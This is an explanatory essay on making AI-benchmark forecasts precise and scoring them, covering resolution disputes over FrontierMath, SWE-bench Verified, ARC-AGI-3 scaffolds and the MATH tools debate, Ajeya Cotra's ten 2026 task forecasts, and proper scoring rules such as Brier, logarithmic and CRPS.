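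Developers often announce results for models that nobody else can use yet. At the end of 2024, the best FrontierMath score was 24% counting o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released, and 2% without it. A survey of forecasts for 2025 was open at the time, and its organizers counted o3's result in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). By that count, the best score had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement.

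The choice of problems can matter as much as the choice of models. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 55% on those held back. The difference was not statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained on the problems it had. Still, a forecast of "at least 50%" would be right on the held-back problems but wrong on OpenAI's 28 and on the full set, where the score was 38%.

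Some omissions are harmless. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python software, without 16 problems that don't run reliably on its computers. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, leaving them out changes the score of one model, GPT-5 Mini, by a tenth of a point.

The metric has to specify how many attempts a model gets. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in each of two runs, but it solved 17% of the problems at least once. AI Digest refused to count OpenAI's reported score of 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts. A programmer fixing a bug can't run the benchmark's hidden tests to find out which of five fixes is right. Yet when Epoch AI reviewed the results of AI Digest's survey, its table listed 71.7% as the record after o3's announcement, so even when the rule is clear, people have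 to apply it each time they copy a number.

### Tools, scaffolds and money

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that passes a model its inputs, stores its notes and runs its tools. Its effect on a score can be larger than the difference between two generations of models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold, at a cost of $26,000. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with another scaffold that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Whether a forecast that Astra would score above 90% was correct would therefore depend on the scaffold used.

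Many news stories compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard scaffold. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this comparison itself. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large gain. The confusion was avoidable, since OpenAI had explained the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, Sol got no further than the first level with the official scaffold but completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

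Tools also affect results. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* compares how many problems various models solved over repeated runs. ChatGPT Agent, the only one that could search the web, solved 14 problems that none of the others did.

A benchmark question should specify how much money can be spent on each problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives every AI the same 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 per problem. An answer counts only if the proof-checking program Lean accepts it. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. AI had recently settled a number of open problems in mathematics, but you can't tell from a list of successes how many other problems people tried or what they spent. When the list and budget are fixed, the result includes the failures too.

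### Deadlines and measurements

A deadline can apply to the day developers finish a model, the day they release it, or the day someone publishes its score. Yudkowsky did not specify which in his original wording of the Olympiad bet.

For claims about scaling, a level of training compute is often a better limit than a date. A higher score in 2027 might come from better training data or a better scaffold, so it would be weak evidence about the effect of scale. One could instead ask about the first model trained with at least 10^27 FLOP. But developers often keep their training compute secret, so the rules would have to name someone whose estimate is final. They would also need a deadline in case nobody trains such a model.

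Different testers can get different scores from the same model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three reasons why OpenAI's own FrontierMath results might differ from Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or let the models compute for longer, and it ran some tests on an older set of 180 problems instead of 290.

A question that names an independent tester can still be hard to settle, because scores depend on how the tester runs the benchmark. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, technical errors interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and it generally marked such problems wrong. That November, it let models work with ten times as much text because they kept reaching the limit. In February 2026, it upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified and retested the main models. Their scores rose significantly, which anyone following its graph could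 have mistaken for progress in the models.

Sometimes nobody has made the measurement a question asks for. The 2025 survey asked for the best score on all seven tasks of RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills. Epoch AI says the organizers had to use a result on five of the seven, from Gemini 3 Pro, and that newer models might have beaten it if anyone had tested them. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The answer for OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after the review appeared. A question therefore needs a date after which its answer is final, even if better information turns up.

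Rounding can decide a close case. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the current version of Tier 4, a score of 97.6%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports it as 98%. A threshold of 98% would be a poor choice because only the rounded score would meet it.

### The MATH dispute

Two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Hypermind, collected predictions of the highest accuracy that anyone would credibly claim for a machine-learning system on the MATH benchmark by June 30, 2023. The answer was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had fine-tuned on worked solutions. The same researchers had another method that did about 10% better, but they had trained it on data that the rules clearly excluded, so it did not count.

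Soon after the deadline, another team reported 84.3% using GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, which lets the model write and run Python programs. One forecaster mentioned the result in an online discussion, and another replied that it would not count, since many mathematics competitions forbid calculators. The person who had posed the question found nothing in its Metaculus text that excluded tools. The restriction was in a comment from early 2022 under a different Metaculus question about MATH.

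The argument against allowing tools was that they change what MATH measures. Some of its problems come from the AIME competition, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model can often write a short program that tries all 1,000 and keeps the one that works, which tests its ability to set up a search rather than to find the idea that makes the problem easy. The human scores used for comparison also came from people without calculators. Barnett later found that an ordinary calculator program could solve many MATH problems, which supports this argument.

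Those who wanted to allow tools thought the benchmark should show what AI can do, and that an AI able to run code will do so. One of them added that the distinction between model and tool is artificial, because the program runs on the same sort of hardware as the model, and a large enough network could contain its own calculator. The other side replied that an exam can ban calculators and still allow mental arithmetic, even though a brain is also a kind of computer.

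This reply seems right to me about where the line is, but it doesn't show that every question should draw it there. Someone who wants to know how well a network reasons should exclude tools, while someone who wants to know what students or engineers will soon be able to hand over to a machine should allow them. Custom doesn't settle the choice either. The same person who objected to calculators on MATH accepted them on MMLU, because many of the exams behind MMLU permit them.

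The 84.3% result came too late to affect the 2023 answer, but forecasts for 2024 were still open. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%. AI had passed this figure months early if tools counted, but the record without tools was still 10 points below it. Barnett and Besiroglu had avoided this problem by writing "without a calculator" into their bet.

### Benchmarks that change before the deadline

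Even if a forecaster specifies all of this, the benchmark may be abandoned. SWE-bench Verified was one of the most widely reported tests of programming. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was that the best score would reach 88% by the end of that year, but it reached 80.9%. Two months later, OpenAI, which had created this version of the test, abandoned it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

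OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the bug description. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

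A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. To reach 88%, it would need 440 correct answers, including at least 22 on faulty problems. It could get some of these by guessing what the tests required, or by having seen the answers in training, since the bugs and their fixes are public. The audit found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. So a forecaster who predicted 88% was partly predicting, probably without meaning to, how much of the test would leak into the training data.

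It is uncertain how much the faults held scores down. Epoch AI doubted that they capped scores at about 80%, because it had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10% and found that models had between them solved 87% of the problems. But the audit made any question still open harder to settle, because OpenAI stopped reporting scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but a question can't simply switch to another test, because 85% on one does not mean the same as 85% on the other.

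FrontierMath is still in use, but some of its problems have changed. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time the corrected version came out on June 12, that share had risen to 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, Epoch AI had corrected 12 and removed 7. If none of those 19 could earn a point in its original form, a flawless mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old version. A forecast of a 90% score could then come true only if scores on the new version counted.

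The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The test was corrected between those dates, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. At launch, AI models had together solved three of the problems. Even if they would also have solved all 12 of the corrected ones, their combined total would have been 15 out of 43, or 35%. Epoch AI had written that some of the problems might stay unsolved by AI for decades, but within 14 months AI had solved every one at least once.

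Forecasting next year's score on a benchmark is of little use once the leading models score close to 100%. In July 2026, people at OpenAI were concerned about GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed four models from three companies above 97%, one of them at 100%.

The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would report a high risk rating for persuasion by the end of the year. At the time, OpenAI rated its models' risks in several categories, from low to critical, and respondents gave a median probability of 40%. In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a new framework that does not include persuasion, so the organizers voided the question. AI Digest expected to void another question, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because the new framework tracks these differently. The organizers eventually resolved it as "yes" because Epoch AI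 judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old definition. That decision was reasonable, but respondents could not have known that only one of the two questions would be resolved.

Voiding a question because a company changed its categories is fair as long as the reason for the change is unrelated to the answer. If the company dropped a category because its models were about to reach the threshold, voiding would remove questions that were about to resolve "yes". It is safer to copy the original definition into the question and name someone who will apply it if the company stops.

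With these gaps filled, the question about Tier 4 might read as follows:

> Will a model that the public can use score at least 90% on the private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, in a single run by Epoch AI that begins before January 1, 2027? The model gets one attempt at each problem and up to 1,000,000 tokens (pieces of text). It may run Python code but may not search the web. If Epoch AI corrects the test, the newest version counts. The question is void if a correction leaves fewer than 40 private problems or if Epoch AI stops running the test. The score on Epoch AI's website on January 31, 2027 is final.

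OpenAI's own figure of 97.6% would not settle this question, which is slightly annoying but clear.

### Ten tasks for 2026

Many interesting abilities have no benchmark. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published ten forecasts about such abilities on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She described an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She thought there was about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do the easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She revisited all ten forecasts on the blog in August.

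| Task | Probability | Cotra's view in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | 20% | Not done |
| Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Make a coherent 4-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Close |
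| Make a film of over 10 minutes that she can't easily tell from festival entries | 20% | Not done, but possible by the end of the year |
| Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones people buy | 80% | Probably done |
| Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, or an equally ambitious visual novel | 20% | Not done |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
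| Write a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish | 20% | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad forecast was the easiest to settle. Several AI systems had perfect scores, so nobody needed a rule like Christiano's for deciding which problem was the hardest. The Pokémon forecast took more judgment because Cotra's criterion hadn't specified whether to compare time, skill or computing power. Claude Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from a ten-year-old's time. Tasks that AI had not done by August could not count as failures yet, because the deadline was December 31.

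The birthday party question stayed unclear because no one had publicly documented an AI organizing one from start to finish. Cotra had asked two AI models for help with the scoring. Fable's answer was that it had probably happened without anyone writing about it, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was that it probably had not happened. She leaned toward Sol's answer, but added that an agent might manage it if someone put in more effort and money than a child's party is worth. Her January post set spending at roughly what one would pay a person to do the same job, but had no rule for what to conclude if nobody tried. A trial would settle the matter, for instance one in which three families each gave an agent a guest list and a budget in December.

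The mathematics paper is the clearest case of a forecast whose wording differed from its intent. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. When Cotra posted that her forecast had failed, several people objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. The objection was correct, because the task was to write a publishable paper from scratch. Cotra agreed that the case was ambiguous, but she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics and considered the task "beaten in spirit". She also thought that AI's poor writing might keep it from meeting the literal criterion even by the end of the year.

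Her account of what she meant is probably accurate, but nobody else could have checked it in January. Whether the paper counts also affects her record. If her 20% forecasts are well judged, about one in five should come true. The paper would be that one, and without it none had come true by August. She could have avoided the problem by making two forecasts, one about proving a publishable theorem and one about writing it up.

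The wording of the Slay the Spire task also changed. In January, Cotra compared the AI with "a top player", and in August with a top player who had practised for 50 hours. The newer version is easier to check, but the change didn't affect the result because the agents she found were far below both standards. As a useful precaution, the original version allowed a similarly complicated game that came out later to be used instead if a model had already been trained on guides to Slay the Spire.

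Cotra also concluded that she had set the two video tasks too close in difficulty. Most of the difficulty of making a good ten-minute film may lie in making a coherent four-minute one, in which case the probabilities should not have been as far apart as 80% and 20%.

### Are checkable tasks the easy ones?

Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She did not think this meant she had to raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as AI taking over AI research completely. One reason was that she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them "disproportionately easier for AI systems". This is also the main objection to forecasting with precise questions.

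A plausible explanation for this is that when a program can check the answers, developers can train a model on thousands of similar tasks and reward each success. They can also track the score and work on raising it. Some respondents in the 2025 survey expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified for this reason, and Epoch AI confirms that raising the score is part of some people's jobs. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench. Its tasks are tidy and provide quick feedback, unlike research on millions of lines of code, so a high score does not imply that AI can do that research.

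Cotra's results fit the objection. Progress was furthest ahead of her expectations in mathematics, where software can check a proof, while organizing a wedding remained far off. Ten tasks are weak evidence, and organizing a wedding is difficult for other reasons too. But if she is right, a set of precise forecasts will tend to overstate how quickly AI is improving at other tasks.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist raised a different worry, that a precise score may not measure the ability people think it does. A language model is trained to continue text, including text by people who make mistakes, so its answers won't necessarily reflect the best it can do. A prompted test therefore measures both whether the model can infer the intended task and whether it can do it.

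A model that misunderstands an unclear prompt looks less capable than it is. But larger models are also better at understanding prompts, so the gain from scale can look too big. Suppose a small model understands the request 40% of the time and then succeeds half the time, for a score of 20%. A larger one understands it 90% of the time and then succeeds 60% of the time, for a score of 54%. The score has risen by 34 points, but the ability the test is supposed to measure has risen by only 10.

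nostalgebraist preferred what he called "ecological" evaluation. To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, one puts food at the end. The equivalent for a language model is to fine-tune it on the task, or to make it part of an agent that earns rewards for succeeding, so that training itself brings out the ability. His main evidence was that GPT-3, when prompted, did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do much more than the prompts revealed, or nearly all of its extra size had been wasted. He wrote that nobody knew which, and then corrected himself in November 2021. A paper from that March had described a method of tuning prompts automatically, which made GPT-style models competitive with BERT models of a similar size. He knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

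Fine-tuning might teach a model the task instead of revealing that it could already do it. He doubted this mattered much, because adjusting only a small part of the network works about as well as adjusting all of it. Developers now train their models to follow instructions, so misunderstood prompts are probably a smaller problem than in 2021. But testers can still underestimate a model badly. With the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored less than two-thirds of what it could. A question about what a model is capable of, rather than how it performs with a given prompt, could allow fine-tuning on a fixed number of examples.

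### Human judges and several indicators

A question can be precise even if a program cannot check the answer. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, for example, consists of private tasks written by professionals, and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. OpenAI acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources. But it covers work whose quality no automatic test can capture, and private tasks are less likely to end up in the training data.

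Human judges can also notice things that an automatic grader's score doesn't show, such as how a model found a correct answer. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved. According to 量子位, he said that earlier AIs had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

The forecaster should name the judges in advance and decide how they will work. In January, Cotra planned to rely on friends who understood AI when a task was hard to test directly, but she did not name them. By August, she was delegating much of the work to two AI models, which gave conflicting answers about the party. Fable also judged at first that AI had done the four-minute video, until Cotra asked for examples and got simple scenes such as fish swimming around.

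Cotra's film forecast names her as the judge and needs only a procedure. Someone could show her 20 pairs of short films, each with one AI film and one festival entry, and ask her which is which. If she gets 15 or more right, she can tell them apart, since guessing would produce that score only about 2% of the time. The rules could also add two judges and require a majority, which would make the result depend less on one person's judgment.

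Several indicators are also harder to distort than one. Alongside the ten tasks, Cotra forecast AI companies' revenue, opinion poll results, and an Epoch AI index that combined 37 benchmarks. Such an index can outlast any single benchmark, but its value depends on which benchmarks it includes, so a question should specify how to handle additions. The survey in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion, and how much AI speeds people up.

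Different measures can give different results. In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts for most benchmarks were fairly close, but revenue was almost twice what respondents expected. Someone who thinks benchmarks miss what matters should choose other indicators beforehand and state which results would count against that view. The view would gain support if AI passed the benchmarks while revenue and productivity barely moved, and lose some if they all rose together.

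## Stating an expectation as probabilities and scoring it

Even when a question has clear resolution criteria, a forecaster has to answer it in a form that others can score. "It will probably reach 88%" does not specify how probable that is. A bare "88%" will almost certainly be off, and readers can't tell whether a miss of 7 points should surprise the forecaster. The forecaster can solve both problems by assigning probabilities to the possible results.

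### Words and percentages that people misread

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

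No attack came. Under the Brier score, explained below, the member who meant 20% would get a penalty of 0.04 and the member who meant 80% would get 0.64, although both had agreed to the same sentence.

Kent drew up a table that assigned numbers to a few phrases. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision, and he gave up trying to get everyone to adopt it. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark later asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what such phrases meant to them. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer.

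The analysts largely agreed on some phrases. 99% of them put "almost certainly" within 10 points of 90%, and 90% put "probably" within 10 points of 75%. But "serious possibility" still had no agreed meaning, and neither did "expect", the verb nostalgebraist used about GPT-3. The most common reading of "expect" was 80%, and only 64% of analysts came within 10 points of that. Words for amounts and dates were no clearer. Nearly half the respondents declined to put a number on "considerable", and some took "the next few years" to mean three years while others took it to mean five. "I expect considerable improvement in the next few years" is therefore vague about the probability, the amount and the date.

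Researchers can score imprecise forecasts afterwards by asking readers what probability the wording implies. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* applies this method to fourteen documents about politics. The method is better than having no score, but it measures readers' interpretation of the forecast, which the writer can always say is mistaken.

A percentage can be misread too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a survey in which several hundred experts make predictions about AI. In 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked the experts what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each one as the closest match to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress.

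The experts had forecast a share of votes, which is different from the probability of a scenario. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario if it happens, and 17% if it doesn't. Her forecast for the share is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 17, or about 23%, more than double her probability.

Readers pointed this out in November 2025. They also objected that a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true. The institute first offered to add the words "best matching", then rewrote the result as a forecast of how the panel would vote. It had a good reason to ask about a vote, which can be counted, because nobody could settle objectively whether progress had been "rapid". But it was wrong to report the answer as if it had asked the simpler question.

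### From one number to a distribution

A forecaster usually states a full forecast as quantiles. The median is the score she thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. She gives a one in ten chance to a result below the 10th percentile and the same chance to a result above the 90th, so the range between them is an 80% interval. To check it, she can ask whether she would rather bet on the result landing inside the interval or on drawing a red ball from a bag of eight red balls and two white ones. If she prefers to bet on the ball, the interval is too narrow.

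A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so that about 80% of results land inside her 80% intervals. Sharpness is how narrow her distributions are. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. A forecast's sharpness is known on the day it is made, but calibration depends on the results.

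For example, the median forecast for the SWE-bench Verified record at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual record was 80.9%. Suppose two forecasters had each centred a normal distribution (a bell curve) on 88. The confident one chose a standard deviation of 3 points, which gives an 80% interval of 84.2 to 91.8, while the cautious one chose 8 points, which gives 77.7 to 98.3.

Both missed by 7.1 points, so they tie if only their central guesses are compared. But the confident forecaster had in effect given less than a 1% chance to a record of 80.9 or lower, while the cautious one had given it 19%. The density, which is the height of each curve at 80.9, is about 0.008 per point for the confident forecaster and 0.034 for the cautious one, so the cautious forecaster had given the actual result roughly four times as much probability.

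If the record had been 87, the confident forecaster's density would have been 0.126, about 2.5 times the other forecaster's 0.049.

(A bell curve is only an approximation here. The cautious forecaster's curve puts almost 7% of its probability on scores above 100, which are impossible, and a careful forecaster would cut that part off and rescale the rest.)

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a number. Higher scores are better in Gneiting and Raftery's convention, but most recent work uses the opposite convention, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). In the formulas below, lower is better.

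The Brier score applies to yes-or-no questions. If p is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(p − o)²

Suppose the forecaster really believes the probability is q. She expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports p = q. If she believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives her an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect a better score than they would get by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

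Many rules that sound fair are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between p and o, without the square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do best to claim certainty. Counting how many results land inside a forecaster's intervals rewards intervals that are too wide, since she can get every one right by predicting a score between 0 and 100. Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score that fixes this by penalizing width as well as misses. For an 80% interval, the penalty is the width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it.

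The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability, or the density, that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, and the difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of 1%, her logarithmic score is 4.6. At 0.1% it would be 6.9, and at zero it would be infinite. The Brier scores for the same three forecasts are almost equal, at 0.980, 0.998 and 1.

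The logarithmic score ignores near misses, because only the density at the exact result counts. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, gives credit for probability placed close by. For every possible threshold y, the forecast implies a probability F(y) that the result will be y or lower. The CRPS takes the Brier score of each of these yes-or-no forecasts and adds them up along the scale:

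CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

Here x is the result, and 1{y ≥ x} is 1 for thresholds at or above it and 0 for those below. The answer is in the same units as the benchmark, and for a forecast that consists of a single number it equals the size of the miss. For a normal forecast with centre μ and standard deviation σ, it works out as

σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (x − μ)/σ

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The table scores the two SWE-bench forecasts and a third with the same centre but a standard deviation of 20.

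| Standard deviation | Density at 80.9 | Logarithmic score | CRPS in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.008 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

The forecast with a standard deviation of 8 scores best under both rules. Under the logarithmic score, the forecast with a standard deviation of 3 scores worst, because it had almost no probability where the result fell. Under the CRPS, the forecast with a standard deviation of 20 scores slightly worse than the one with 3, because so much of its probability lay far from the result.

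Under these rules, a forecaster also gets the best expected score by reporting the spread she believes. If the cautious forecaster believes her standard deviation is 8, she expects a logarithmic score of 3.50 for reporting 8, compared with 5.57 for reporting 3 and 3.99 for reporting 20. Lower scores are better, so both misreports worsen her expected score, and overstating her confidence worsens it more than overstating her uncertainty.

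One result does not show that a standard deviation of 8 was right. A confident forecaster whose standard deviation of 3 was correct would still miss by 7.1 points or more about 2% of the time. Distinguishing bad luck from overconfidence requires scoring many forecasts.

### Too few questions

Benchmark forecasters rarely have many forecasts to score. Suppose someone gives ten independent 80% intervals. If they capture 80% of results in the long run, there is still a 12% chance that six or fewer of the ten results will fall inside. If they capture only 60%, there is a 17% chance that eight or more will fall inside, and she will wrongly appear well calibrated.

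Benchmark questions, like most of the conditions in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, are rarely independent. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide about as much information about average performance as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 1.8 independent questions, so a forecaster who does well on ten benchmarks in one year may have made only one correct judgment.

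### Calibration without knowledge

Even a long, calibrated record may not show that someone knows anything about the subject. *Predictions as statements and decisions* notes that good calibration is necessary for good forecasting but not sufficient. Suppose it rains exactly every other day. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain each morning is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of those days, but has missed the pattern. Their Brier score is 0.25 every day, while someone who uses the pattern to forecast scores zero.

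Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved the much stronger result that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, even if an opponent chooses the weather to make her fail. Their paper took seven years to get into print, and Sergiu Hart writes in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that journals repeatedly rejected it on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

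Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker". If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, she could calculate the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. Over many days, the frequency of rain would match her forecasts. So the forecaster has a good reply to every rainmaker strategy. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for finite two-player games, then implies that if the players may choose at random, a single strategy does well against every rainmaker, and the forecaster can use it without knowing anything about her opponent.

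The forecaster needs the randomness because, with a fixed rule, the rainmaker can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The forecasts are then not calibrated. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) explains that David Oakes used an argument of this kind to show that no fixed rule is calibrated for every sequence. Rounding each forecast up or down at random by a small amount is enough to avoid this problem.

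Nobody is likely to fake a record on AI benchmarks in this way. Hart shows that N³ forecasts are enough to guarantee an average calibration error of at most 1/N, which means 1,000 forecasts for an error of 10 percentage points. The theorem matters because it shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject, so calibration alone can't prove knowledge. Hart also mentions a procedure that takes anyone else's forecasts and is guaranteed to beat their Brier score by the amount of their calibration error. So a poorly calibrated expert may still know a great deal, and someone who knows nothing about the subject can correct the expert's probabilities.

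### Comparison with a baseline

A better test of knowledge is whether a forecaster beats someone who made no effort. For benchmarks, there are two obvious opponents. One predicts no change from the current record, and the other extends the recent trend. A skill score expresses the comparison as

1 − (forecaster's average score)/(baseline's average score)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and a forecaster who only matches the baseline scores 0. Both averages have to cover the same questions, because some benchmarks are easier to predict than others.

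When the 2025 survey was open, the highest reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 71.7%. A forecast of no change would have missed the final record by 9.2 points. Measured against that baseline, the cautious forecaster's CRPS of 4.2 gives a skill of 0.54, and the confident forecaster's 5.4 gives 0.41. But the 71.7% was the best of five attempts and should not have counted. With a lower starting point, the no-change forecast would have missed by more, and both forecasters would have had higher skill scores. The baseline therefore needs to be written down in advance too.

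Skill scores are generally improper, even when built from a proper score, because they divide by the baseline's score. Gneiting and Raftery note that for skill scores based on the Brier score, the benefit of gaming becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. With five or ten questions, it is safer to report the forecaster's and the baseline's average scores side by side.

The extrapolated trend is usually the harder baseline to beat. A forecaster who only matches it may be right about everything, but she has added nothing you couldn't have learned by extending the line on a graph. To beat it, she has to know why the trend will speed up or slow down.

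### Registering the reasons

Jacob Steinhardt, in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, published his reasons along with his numbers. Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, made his forecast in July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group. He wanted to predict the best score on MATH, the set of competition problems, as of June 30, 2023. Google's Minerva model had just raised the record from about 7% to about 50%. The group asked why Minerva had done so well, what errors it still made, and how much more technical writing was available to train on. (Steinhardt was also the judge if the answer proved ambiguous, which he called "a bit sketchy".)

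He then listed possible sources of further gains and estimated how large each might be. A year later, after a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 had reached 69.6%, he estimated how much each source had contributed. The table shows both sets of estimates in percentage points.

| Source of improvement | Expected in 2022 | His estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to choose among many sampled answers than a majority vote | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0, because the method that did this used excluded data |
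| Fine-tuning on more mathematical text | About 5 | −1, because GPT-4's fine-tuning used less of it |
| Better prompts for step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8, from training on step-by-step solutions |
| A better balance between model size and training text | 4, but probably wouldn't happen | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More training text overall | Not listed | 2 |

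He had said it was easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was 18.

The result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH, so by the usual standard his forecast was good, but the list shows mistakes that are not visible in the percentile. He forgot that the next model would train on more text as well as being bigger, and that it could be worse than the old one in some respects, as GPT-4 was in its fine-tuning data. His median must also have been above 69.6%, which implies a larger gain than the 14 points he could easily imagine from the list. The difference presumably came from the overall trends he had also looked at.

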